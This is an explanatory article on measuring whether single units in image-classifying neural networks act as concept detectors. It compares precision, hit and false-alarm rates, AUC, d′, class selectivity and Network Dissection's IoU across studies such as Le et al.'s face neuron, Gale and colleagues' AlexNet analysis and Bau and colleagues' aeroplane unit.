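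The names of these measures vary between papers. Gale and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as above, but when interpreting their results they use the term for 1 minus precision, the share of images above the threshold that lack the concept. In the example with a 1% base rate, the false-alarm rate is 2% in the first sense and 71% in the second. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats the concept as a prediction of whether the unit will fire, so its "recall" is precision as defined here, and its "precision" is the hit rate.

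### Measures that don't fix a threshold in advance

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest activation to the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it, with ties counted as half. It is 1 when the two groups separate perfectly and 0.5 when the activations rank them no better than chance. After a ReLU, many images may tie at zero, which pulls the AUC towards 0.5.

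Informedness is H − F at a given threshold, and maximum informedness is its highest value over all thresholds. On a plot of the ROC curve, it is the greatest height of the curve above the diagonal that represents guessing. For an on-off unit, which has only one useful threshold, Powers's formula gives

AUC = (H − F + 1) / 2

The unit with 80% hits and 2% false alarms has an informedness of 0.78 and an AUC of 0.89, whether its precision is 29% or 98%.

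Neuroscientists often use d-prime, written d′, which compares the difference between the two means with the spread of the two groups:

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²)/2)

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations on images with the concept, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those on images without it. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* uses this formula to compare neurons' responses to faces and to other images.

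If both groups are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, d′ is closely related to the other measures. *Towards Effective Deep Neural Network Approach for Multi-Trial P300-based Character Recognition* (2024), which simulates a device for spelling by brain signals, uses the relations

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) = √2 Z(AUC)

where Z converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a standard Gaussian. The two overlapping Gaussian groups discussed earlier, with means one standard deviation apart, have a d′ of 1, an AUC of 0.76 and a maximum informedness of 0.38.

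A low cut-off for d′ can include neurons that are only slightly selective. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* selected cells with a peak d′ of at least 0.2 for faces over objects. Under the Gaussian assumption, a d′ of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.56, so a random face would produce a stronger response than a random object 56% of the time. The peak is also the highest of several noisy values from different time windows, so it tends to overstate the true value. The cut-off is reasonable for deciding which cells to study further, but not for calling a cell a face detector.

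The Gaussian relations can be misleading for sparse units. For the on-off unit with 80% hits and 2% false alarms, d′ is 2.90 when calculated as the difference between the Z values, but 2.60 when calculated from the means and standard deviations. A researcher who reports d′ should therefore specify the formula and preferably show both histograms.

### Class-conditional mean activation selectivity

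Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a measure that Gale and colleagues call class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS. To calculate it, one averages a unit's activations over the images of each class. With μ_max for the highest class mean and μ_rest for the mean over all the other classes,

CCMAS = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

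After a ReLU, the result ranges from 0, when all the class means are equal, to 1, when the unit fires for only one class. For a convolutional unit, Morcos and colleagues first average the activation over all positions in the feature map. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* uses an index of the same form to compare a cell's average responses to faces and to other images.

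CCMAS is a comparison of averages, and a few strong responses can dominate an average. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally large classes, and a unit outputs 100 on 10% of the images in one class, 100 on 0.5% of the images in every other class, and 0 otherwise. The means are 10 and 0.5, so

CCMAS = (10 − 0.5) / (10 + 0.5) ≈ 0.90

Yet the unit does not fire on 90% of the images in its preferred class. With 1,000 images per class, it fires on 100 images of that class and 4,995 images from other classes, so its precision is about 2%.

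The score is high because CCMAS depends only on the ratio of the two means, R, which is 20 here. CCMAS equals (R − 1)/(R + 1). For an on-off unit, R is also H/F, and with 1,000 equal classes precision is R/(R + 999). A precision of 50% therefore requires an R of 999, which gives a CCMAS of 0.998. As CCMAS rises by less than 0.1, from 0.90 to 0.998, precision rises from 2% to 50%.

Gale and colleagues constructed further examples. A unit that fires on a single image has a CCMAS of 1, the same as a unit that fires strongly on every image of one class and on nothing else. A unit that responds strongly to everything but slightly more to one class can have a CCMAS of 0.06, even if the images that activate it most all belong to that class, because the high activations shared by all classes enlarge the denominator. The Treves-Rolls measure has the same sensitivity to an added constant.

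Chance can also produce high scores. The lottery unit fires on 2% of images, which is an average of one of the 50 images in each class of ImageNet's validation set. If it fires on five images in its best class, that class has five times the average activation, so CCMAS is (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.67. A score of 0.67 on this dataset therefore isn't enough to show that a unit firing this rarely prefers some classes to others.

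Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information. This measures how much knowing the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about an image's class. The two measures can rank units in opposite orders. A unit that fires on every image from 500 of 1,000 equal classes, and on no others, has a CCMAS of only 0.33 but provides one bit of information, the most an on-off unit can. A unit that fires on all images of just one class has a CCMAS of 1 but provides only about 0.01 bits on average, because it is nearly always silent. In their networks, batch normalisation lowered class selectivity and raised mutual information. (They also found class selectivity to be a poor predictor of a unit's importance to the network.)

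CCMAS has to be modified when activations can be negative, because its denominator can approach zero. Zhang and colleagues used absolute values plus a tiny constant in the denominator, and compared the highest class mean with the mean over all classes, including the highest. They applied this index to a vision transformer with GELUs, which are smooth activation functions similar to the ReLU that turn some negative inputs into small negative outputs. The modified index is almost exactly 1 whenever the highest class mean is positive and the overall mean is negative, even if both are close to zero. A high value could therefore reflect a small difference around zero, unlike a high value of the original index after a ReLU.

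### Rare concepts and incomplete labels

The table compares the measures for three on-off units, one of which is shown at two base rates. The last unit fires on every image from two of 1,000 equally sized classes and on no other images, but the label covers only one of them.

| Unit and dataset | Firing frequency | Precision | Informedness | AUC | d′ | CCMAS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
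| 80% hits, 2% false alarms, base rate 1% | 2.8% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 2.6 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 80% hits, 2% false alarms, base rate 50% | 41% | 98% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 2.6 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 10% hits, 0.5% false alarms, base rate 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.095 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Fires on two whole classes, label for one | 0.2% | 50% | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 45 | 0.998 | 0.71 |

Correlation here is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the activation and a label that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Like precision, it changes with the base rate.

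For the unit that fires on two classes, every measure except precision and correlation is extremely high. The label is too narrow if the classes are two kinds of owl, and the unit is polysemantic if they are owls and fire engines. Either way, half of the images that activate the unit lack the labelled concept. The false-alarm rate stays low because the other class makes up only one in 999 of the images without the label.

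Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this kind of insensitivity. In one test, they randomly removed about half of the labels for a unit's concept, which makes the concept too specific. In the other, they added labels to random images until the concept was about twice as common, which makes it too general. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often its score fell by more than 0.001.

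With labels missing, detection AUC fell for only 53% of units, the hit rate for 46%, and the difference between the two mean activations for 60%. Precision fell for nearly all units, but adding labels never lowered it. If a unit fires only on dogs, it also fires only on animals, so its precision is as high for "animal" as for "dog". Only five measures passed both tests, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate.

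The 0.001 requirement explains part of the failure. If a perfect detector's concept appears in 0.1% of images, removing half the labels lowers its AUC from 1 to 0.99975. The drop is in the right direction but too small to count. Still, the insensitivity seems to matter in practice. Oikarinen and colleagues also took units whose correct concept they knew, scored many pairings of these units with concepts, and checked whether correct pairings ranked above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, correlation scored 0.88, AUC 0.76 and precision 0.67.

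Powers, by contrast, argues for measures that don't depend on the base rate, because the experimenter usually can't control how common a condition is. This is a good reason to use informedness or AUC when comparing a unit across datasets. But someone who wants to infer from a strong activation that an image contains a face needs precision, which depends on how common faces are. Reporting H and F at a stated threshold serves both purposes, since a reader can then calculate precision for any base rate.

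### The face neuron of 2012

The popular idea that a histogram can reveal a concept detector comes largely from *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Le et al., 2012). Le and colleagues trained a nine-layer network without labels on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then searched for a neuron that could distinguish faces from other images.

"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" tests how well single neurons distinguish faces from other images. Its test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild and the rest were random images from ImageNet. Each neuron's score was its best accuracy across 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation. The best neuron reached 81.7%. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 linear filters,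 taken from random patches of the training images, scored 74%.

Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and the threshold on the test set, which inflates the result somewhat. The effect is probably small with 37,000 images, and the best neuron in the untrained network, which had the same advantage, reached only 67.0%. When they removed the training images in which a standard face detector had found a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. This is good evidence that the neuron became selective by seeing faces in training. It also suggests that the neuron wasn't mainly picking up other differences between the two image collections, such as framing, though these may have contributed.

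It is less clear whether the neuron was a detector. At this base rate, an accuracy of 81.7% could mean anything from a hit rate of 48% with no false alarms to a hit rate of 100% with a false-alarm rate of 28%. For example, a hit rate of 75% would imply a false-alarm rate of about 15%. Precision would then be 74% on the test set but only 14% on a dataset in which 3% of images showed faces. Faces may well have been that rare in training, since a face detector found them in less than 3% of patches sampled from the video frames.

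Le and colleagues drew the histogram in the main text with equal numbers of faces and distractors, which made the separation look cleaner than it would on ordinary images. If faces outnumber distractors four to one in some bin of a balanced histogram, an image in that bin has an 80% chance of being a face. If faces made up 35% of the images, as they do in the test set, the chance would be 68%, and if they made up 3%, it would be 11%. An appendix shows the histograms for the full test set, and the conclusion that the network had learned concept detectors comes from there. The difference between the face and distractor histograms establishes that the neuron is selective, but how well it detects faces depends on how much the two overlap.

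The same method found neurons for cats and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%. Always answering "no" would again have scored 64.8%, so these neurons were also selective, but they were even less reliable as detectors than the face neuron.

### Selective neurons that fire half the time

Sun, Wang and Tang found strong selectivity in neurons that are not sparse. In *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, they trained a network to recognise people from about 290,000 photographs of 12,000 individuals and examined the 512 neurons in its top hidden layer. On a separate set of 46,594 face images, the average neuron fired on 26,565, or 57%. Because the set contained only faces, they split the histograms by person and by attributes such as sex, race and age.

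These histograms looked very different from those of the whole dataset. For photographs of a given person, some neurons were almost always active and others almost always silent. Neurons were also selective for several attributes, including being male, bald or elderly, although the training labels gave only people's identities. Selectivity was weaker for attributes that are visually ambiguous or can vary between photographs of the same person, such as hair colour.

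Sun and colleagues found that for some people and attributes, the best single neuron classified about 97% of images correctly. They tested the neurons on people who were not in the training data and adjusted for the different sizes of the two groups, so that always answering "no" would score 50%. If that adjustment weights both groups equally, the accuracy is (H + 1 − F)/2, and 97% corresponds to an informedness of 0.94.

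A typical neuron could not identify one person with 97% accuracy based only on whether it fires. If it fires on 57% of all images, it also fires on about 57% of images of other people, so a threshold of zero would give at most 72% accuracy, even if it fired on every photograph of the right person. A neuron that reaches 97% must fire unusually rarely or often, or respond to that person at a strength that few other faces produce.

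The neurons' on-off states are still very informative together. After Sun and colleagues reduced each activation to on or off, the network's accuracy at judging whether two photographs showed the same person fell only from 98.70% to 97.67%. Frequent firing helps because an on-off neuron that fires on half the images can convey one bit per image, while one that fires on 2% of them can convey at most 0.14 bits.

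Even the best single neurons would not be precise detectors of a rarely photographed person. At a 97% hit rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, if the person appeared in 1% of the images, about three quarters of the images above the threshold would show someone else.

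## What makes a unit a concept detector

Researchers use the name "concept detector" for units that meet very different standards. By the most lenient one, the images that activate a unit most strongly have something in common, and many units in trained networks pass. By the strictest one, the unit responds more strongly to every image with the concept than to any image without it. Gale and colleagues found no such unit among the 5,210 they tested in AlexNet. Four criteria are in use, roughly from weak to strict:

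1. The unit's strongest images share a concept.
2. The places where the unit is most active overlap the concept's pixels.
3. At some threshold, the unit has a high hit rate and few false alarms over the whole dataset.
4. Every image with the concept activates the unit more than every image without it.

All four criteria depend on how the unit ranks images or positions, not on the size of its activations. Raising every activation to the fourth power would make the histogram's tail much heavier without changing the ranking, so the histogram's shape can't show whether a unit meets any of the criteria.

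### Agreement among the strongest images

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) studied a network with AlexNet's architecture, trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. They showed online workers the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, with the region it responded to highlighted. The workers named a common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes.

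A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its theme. Zhou and colleagues kept units with a precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer. In the last convolutional layer, a unit for lamps scored 84% and one for shrubs 54%. They count 115 of that layer's 256 units as not detecting objects, which leaves 141 that do, although the training labels named only scenes.

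This criterion uses very little of the histogram. If the 60 images came from the set of about 200,000 that the paper uses elsewhere, they are the top 0.03% by activation. A perfect score therefore doesn't show how the unit responds to most images of the concept.

The workers also chose the theme after seeing the images, and choosing a theme that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs, doesn't lower precision.

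Labels derived from the images that activate a unit most strongly can also be wrong. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived two labels for one ResNet-18 unit from its high-activation images, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When they checked the labels, the activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second. The check is an improvement, but it measures only the hit rate, which is how often the unit activates on images of the concept, so a unit that activates on every image would score 1.

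Some researchers generate an image that activates the unit strongly instead of searching for photographs that do. Gale and colleagues asked volunteers whether such images showed a recognisable object, animal or place. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of AlexNet's output units, but for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the fully connected layer after it. Far fewer hidden units pass this test than the one with photographs, partly because the generated-image test excludes colours and textures, which Zhou and colleagues allowed.

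Zhou and colleagues also ran a more demanding test on 8,220 annotated images. They measured average precision, which is the mean precision as the threshold falls and the hit rate rises. Average precision was 81.1% for beds, 47.2% for buildings and 12.7% for wardrobes. The network's units therefore varied greatly in how well they picked out, across a dataset, the objects that the researchers had identified from the images with the strongest activations.

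### Network Dissection step by step

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a dataset that already had labels. They merged five collections of images into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. The procedure for one unit is:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position of its feature map.
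2. Pool these values and find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the label map by interpolation, and mark every pixel at or above T. The marked pixels are the mask, M.
4. For each concept, with labelled pixels L, add up the pixels over the images and compute the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector of it if the IoU is above 0.04.

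The formula in the fourth step is

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

It gives 1 if the mask and the concept coincide and 0 if they never touch. In terms of the precision P and hit rate H of the marked pixels,

IoU = 1 / (1/P + 1/H − 1)

so a high score requires both. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires on pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Its IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". IoU was also one of the five measures that passed both of their tests with missing and extra labels. The formula is therefore a sound choice, and the doubts about Network Dissection concern the threshold and the cut-off.

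The threshold differs between versions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) and the workshop paper *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba) both used the top 0.5% of activations. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used the top 1%. They also replaced the human labels with labels from a segmentation network, which automatically assigns a concept to each pixel.

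Network Dissection is stricter than the test with 60 images, at least for objects. Zhou, Bau and Torralba found 81 object detectors in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, compared with 141 in the 2015 count. The two networks may not have been identical, so the stricter criterion might not explain the whole difference.

### What the fixed quantile does

Network Dissection sets T at a fixed quantile of each unit's own distribution, so it treats every unit as equally sparse. A unit that fires at 60% of positions and one that fires at 1% both get a mask covering 0.5% of positions. This makes units with different scales comparable, but the score doesn't reflect how often a unit fires.

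The fixed size of the mask also limits the IoU. If the mask covers a share q of all pixels and the concept a share c, the intersection can be no larger than the smaller of the two and the union no smaller than the larger, so

highest possible IoU = min(q, c) / max(q, c)

With q = 0.5% and a concept that covers 5% of pixels, the limit is 0.1, which is reached when every marked pixel belongs to the concept. The table gives the limit for other concepts, and the precision and hit rate at which a 0.5% mask reaches the cut-off of 0.04.

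| Concept's share of pixels | Highest IoU, 0.5% mask | Highest IoU, 1% mask | Precision at IoU 0.04 | Hit rate at IoU 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 81% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.05 | out of reach | out of reach |

The same cut-off is thus lenient for small concepts and strict for large ones. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of pixels, the unit counts as a detector for a concept that also covers 0.5% even if 92% of its marked pixels lie elsewhere, but it cannot pass for a concept that covers 20%.

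These limits are exact only for concepts such as colours, which have labels throughout the dataset. For other concepts, the sums leave out images that have no labels in the concept's category (textures, for example), and the mask may cover more or less than 0.5% of the remaining images.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that, across 100 random units, lower thresholds, which give larger masks, produced more colour labels, and higher thresholds produced more object labels. The limit on IoU partly explains this, since a larger mask can overlap more of a large concept. But the labels also differed between high and low activation ranges that contained equal shares of the values. The paper attributes this to units responding to different concepts at different levels of activation, in which case using a single threshold would reveal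 only one of them.

A fixed threshold can miss a concept whose images are among those that activate a unit most. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit in ResNet-18 for which the class "ocean" had an IoU of 0, although ocean scenes were among the nine images with the highest average activation over the feature map. A moderate response across a whole picture of the sea could give a high average without exceeding the threshold anywhere, which would explain the result. For another unit in the same network, however, concepts with a high IoU also tended to have a high AUC.

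Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is a choice. They report that other values change the number of detectors in every network but keep the networks in the same order. This is enough for comparing networks, but not for showing that any one unit is a concept detector. Even the best unit shown on the *Network Dissection* project page has an IoU of 0.293, which corresponds to 45% precision and a 45% hit rate if the two are equal.

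Still, the cut-off is high enough that some units fail it. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of an AlexNet's last convolutional layer and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of the same units, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The mixtures' masks were the same size as the original units' masks, so the original units must have matched the concepts better than random mixtures do.

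Human raters also judged that the method's label described the images for 71% of the interpretable units in that layer, compared with 91% for labels written by people. However, the raters saw only 15 images per unit, chosen for their strong activations, so this check again covers only the extreme end of the histogram.

### The aeroplane unit

The best-known example from the 2020 version is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. The network was not given labels for aeroplanes, though five of the scene classes related to aviation. Among 1,825 concepts, the unit matched aeroplanes best, with an IoU of 9.0%.

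The IoU of 0.09 is low partly because the mask covers 1% of all pixels and aeroplanes probably cover much less. Suppose half the images in the five aviation classes show aeroplanes that fill a fifth of the picture, and no other images show any. Aeroplanes then cover 0.14% of pixels, and the highest possible IoU is 0.14. An IoU of 0.09 would mean that the mask covers about 69% of the aeroplane pixels, but only 9% of the mask lies on aeroplanes. Errors in the reference labels could lower the score further, since the segmentation network reaches a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

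Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on images from ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. Separate histograms showed clearly higher activations for the 1,000 aeroplane images than for the 1,000 others. A threshold of 23.4 gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

This is good evidence of selectivity, and it is stronger than a list of top images because it includes aeroplanes that the unit missed. It is less clear how well the unit would detect aeroplanes in ordinary use. Balanced accuracy determines only the informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate and is 0.71 here. If the unit makes both kinds of error equally often, it has 85.6% hits and 14.4% false alarms. On the whole of ImageNet, where about 0.2% of images belong to the aeroplane classes, only 1.2% of the images above the threshold would show an aeroplane. If the unit had 71%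 hits and no false alarms, the balanced accuracy would be the same, but every image above the threshold would show an aeroplane.

Bau and colleagues use the same IoU procedure to count the concepts matched in each layer. They count each concept once, even when several units match it.

### Hits and false alarms over a whole dataset

Gale and colleagues applied the third and fourth criteria to AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). Dropping misclassified images should make units look more selective, because it removes many of the images in which the network failed to detect the object.

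Many units scored highly on the lenient measures. In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9 among the 60 images that activated them most, and 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9. But the most selective units all had a poor hit rate, many false alarms or both. The highest hit rate at perfect precision was 8%, for a unit that responds to monarch butterflies. At least one image of something else activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

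Unit 1199 of fc6 has the kind of histogram that people associate with concept detectors. Its activation was exactly zero for 596,734 images, or 83%, and the nonzero activations formed a long tail closer to an exponential than to a Gaussian. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were under 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the dataset. The other monarch images were spread over the whole range of activations, including 72 at zero.

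A lower threshold finds more monarchs but also many more other things. Gale and colleagues state that at the threshold where informedness peaks, at 0.82, over 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. Their own figures put that share slightly lower, at no more than about 98.7%, because 5.8% of monarchs produced zero activation, which limits the hit rate to 94.2% and the false-alarm rate to 12.2%. By either figure, nearly all the images above the threshold were not monarchs.

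That threshold, however, is unfavourable to the unit, because informedness gives equal weight to one percentage point of hits, about 12 monarchs, and one point of false alarms, about 7,200 other images. With a concept this rare, maximising informedness almost always produces many false alarms. A threshold between this one and the top 60 would give a more moderate balance. The paper also reports hit rates at 95% precision, which were low too, but not whether any unit detects more than half of a class with precision above 50%.

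Gale and colleagues then turned to units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using 100,000 ImageNet images of which 300 showed buses. Three of the 49 units show the range:

| Network and training data | IoU for buses | Fires on buses | Fires on other images | Buses among the 100 strongest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 |
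| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 100% | 91.4% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 |

All three responded more strongly to buses on average. Among the images that activated the VGG-16 unit most, buses were about 180 times as common as in the whole dataset. But none of the 49 units had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, so none would have met the 75% standard of 2015. Most of them also fired on more than half of the images without buses. These "detectors" would therefore not have a tall spike at zero in a histogram with one activation value per image.

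Some recent work still confirms labels mainly by the hit rate. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examined 64 units of InceptionV3 and confirmed a label if at least 80% of images of the concept activated the unit. Of the 32 units that passed, 29 also responded significantly more strongly to images of the concept than to other images. One confirmed unit, labeled snowy mountains, fired on 95% of the target images and 52.6% of the rest. If 1% of images showed snowy mountains, fewer than 2% of the images that activated the unit would show them.

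A threshold of zero makes units that respond weakly to many other images look less selective than they are. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026), a unit for bathtubs fired on every bathtub image and on 52% of the others, but its median activation was 4.79 for bathtubs and 0.05 for the rest. A higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports how the false-alarm rate falls as the threshold rises from zero to 60%, presumably of the unit's maximum. On images from Google, the rate fell from 28% to 0.5% for pedestrian crossings and from 85% to 2.9% for the central reservation of a road. Even if raising the threshold lost no hits, which is unlikely, precision would be 66% for crossings and 26% for central reservations if each appeared in 1% of images.

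### Localist units and grandmother cells

A unit is localist for a class if every member of the class activates it more strongly than any non-member does. Neuroscientists call the biological version a grandmother cell, after an imaginary neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. A localist unit has an AUC of 1 and a hit rate of 100% at perfect precision. Like the detector of people described earlier, it need not be sparse.

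Gale and colleagues found no localist units in AlexNet. Jeffrey Bowers, one of the group, and other colleagues had earlier found many in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Some of these units perfectly separated one letter or word from all others. They appeared when the network had to recall a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time.

Bowers and colleagues explain this by the "superposition catastrophe". If many shared units represent each word, the patterns for two words held in memory at once can blend into an ambiguous one. A unit reserved for one word avoids this problem. An image classifier processes one image at a time, so it benefits less from such units. The explanation fits both results, but the recurrent networks were also much smaller than AlexNet, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in size might be the real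 cause.

Researchers also dispute whether the cortex contains grandmother cells, partly because they define the term differently. By some definitions, a localist neuron may respond to several categories as long as it responds most strongly to one. Experimenters can also show an animal only a limited number of images, and a neuron that separates one class perfectly in a small set may fail in a larger one. An image classifier doesn't have this limitation, so the absence of localist units in AlexNet is better established than any claim about their presence in the brain.

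The fourth criterion is too strict for most purposes, since one mislabelled photograph can disqualify a unit, and failing it shows only that the unit is imperfect.

### Parts, varieties and concepts without a label

A unit with a low hit rate for a class may still detect something else very well. The 2015 study found six units for lamps, each responding to a particular type, and nine for people at different scales or in different activities. If six types of lamp were equally common, a perfect detector of one type would have a hit rate of only 17% for "lamp". A unit for wheels would have many false alarms for "bus" because cars have wheels too.

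The choice of label matters even when everyone looks at the same images. Network Dissection labeled one unit "crosswalk", but people described it as responding to horizontal lines. Zhou, Bau and colleagues point out that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden. ImageNet's class labels, which Gale and colleagues used, are narrower still, with only one label per photograph. They suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes.

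This defence is reasonable but needs a limit. Every unit is a perfect detector of "images that activate this unit above the threshold", so if researchers may adjust the concept until it fits, every unit will count as a detector. People must be able to apply the concept from a description, without seeing the activations, and researchers should measure the hit and false-alarm rates on images they did not use to choose it. For unit 1199, someone could propose "orange wings with black veins", have people label new images for it, and measure both rates. Until then, an unnamed feature is a possible explanation of the false alarms, not evidence that the unit is a detector.

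### Facts, function and the word "detector"

Much of the disagreement is about what the word "detector" means. Nobody disputes that unit 1199 has zero activation for 72 monarch images, or that unit 150 responds more to aeroplanes than to other things. Gale and colleagues write that how selective a detector must be is "a terminological point". One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit responds to most images of the category, and most of the images it responds to belong to the category. This standard is close to what people ordinarily expect of a smoke or metal detector, and much weaker than localist selectivity.

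The meaning of "detector" is still changing. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which concerns features extracted from a layer by a second network, defines detecting a concept as responding to all examples of it, whatever else the unit responds to. In the paper's terms, a group of units separates a concept if every example of the concept activates all the units and every other input fails to activate at least one. A group can therefore separate a concept that none of its units separates alone. By these definitions, the bus units come close to detecting buses but are far from separating them.

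Other disagreements are factual, such as whether units fit narrower concepts better than class labels, which further labelling could settle, and whether the network uses a unit as its label implies. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or changing the unit alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. He concludes that individual units often meet neither condition. He also cites the philosopher Tim Räz, who finds the evidence for concepts in single units compelling but wants researchers to combine several methods.

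The best evidence about the units' function comes from Bau and colleagues, who forced units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 to output zero and measured how well the network could tell one scene class from all the others. For ski resorts, removing the four most important units, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it only to 77.7%. Over all 365 classes, removing the 492 least important units lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

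The network relies on a small group of units for each scene, and for ski resorts the labels of those units make sense. But without the 492 units, accuracy over all classes fell from 53.3% to 2.1%, so the reduced network may have kept its score on ski resorts partly by classifying many other scenes as ski resorts. The experiment also measured scene recognition rather than object detection, and a unit that responds somewhat more to snow than to other things could help the network recognise ski resorts without detecting snow reliably. One could test the snow label directly by removing only the unit labelled "snow" and comparing the effect on images of the same scene class with and without snow.

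## What weak and negative responses show

The images that activate a unit most strongly may not show what causes its other responses. Weaker activations may come from a different kind of image, and strongly negative pre-activations may come from a specific feature that suppresses the unit. A unit with a two-sided, bell-shaped distribution can therefore still be selective, with one feature producing its highest values and another its lowest. Researchers have to look at images from the whole range to find this out, including those with negative pre-activations, which a ReLU sets to zero.

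### How much the strongest images leave out

The images that activate a unit most strongly are a biased sample because they are selected by their activation. If the unit's activations on 50,000 images are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the 15 strongest images all have activations above about 8, while half of all images have activations below 0.7. Looking only at those 15 leaves out every image with an activation between 0 and 8, which is 99.97% of the dataset.

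This would matter little if weak responses hardly affected the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested that on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in ImageNet's validation set. (The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.) They defined a unit's impact on an image as

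impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

Each change is the value with the unit minus the value without it, as a share of the network's total over all images. A positive impact means the unit helped. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the unit's mean activation and calculated what share of the total impact, ignoring signs, came from the strongest ones. For comparison, the last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the share of a unit's total activation that the same images would account for if its activations were exponentially distributed. For the strongest fraction β of images, that share is β(1 − ln β).

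| Strongest images | Impact, first layer | Impact, last group of layers | Impact, all units | Share of activation if exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

The 15 strongest images have nearly nine times the impact of average images, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the total. Apart from the last row, the figures for all units are close to those for an exponential distribution. This may be partly a coincidence, since no single group of layers matches as well. The match still makes the result less surprising, because even in a distribution with a long tail, most of the total comes from moderate values.

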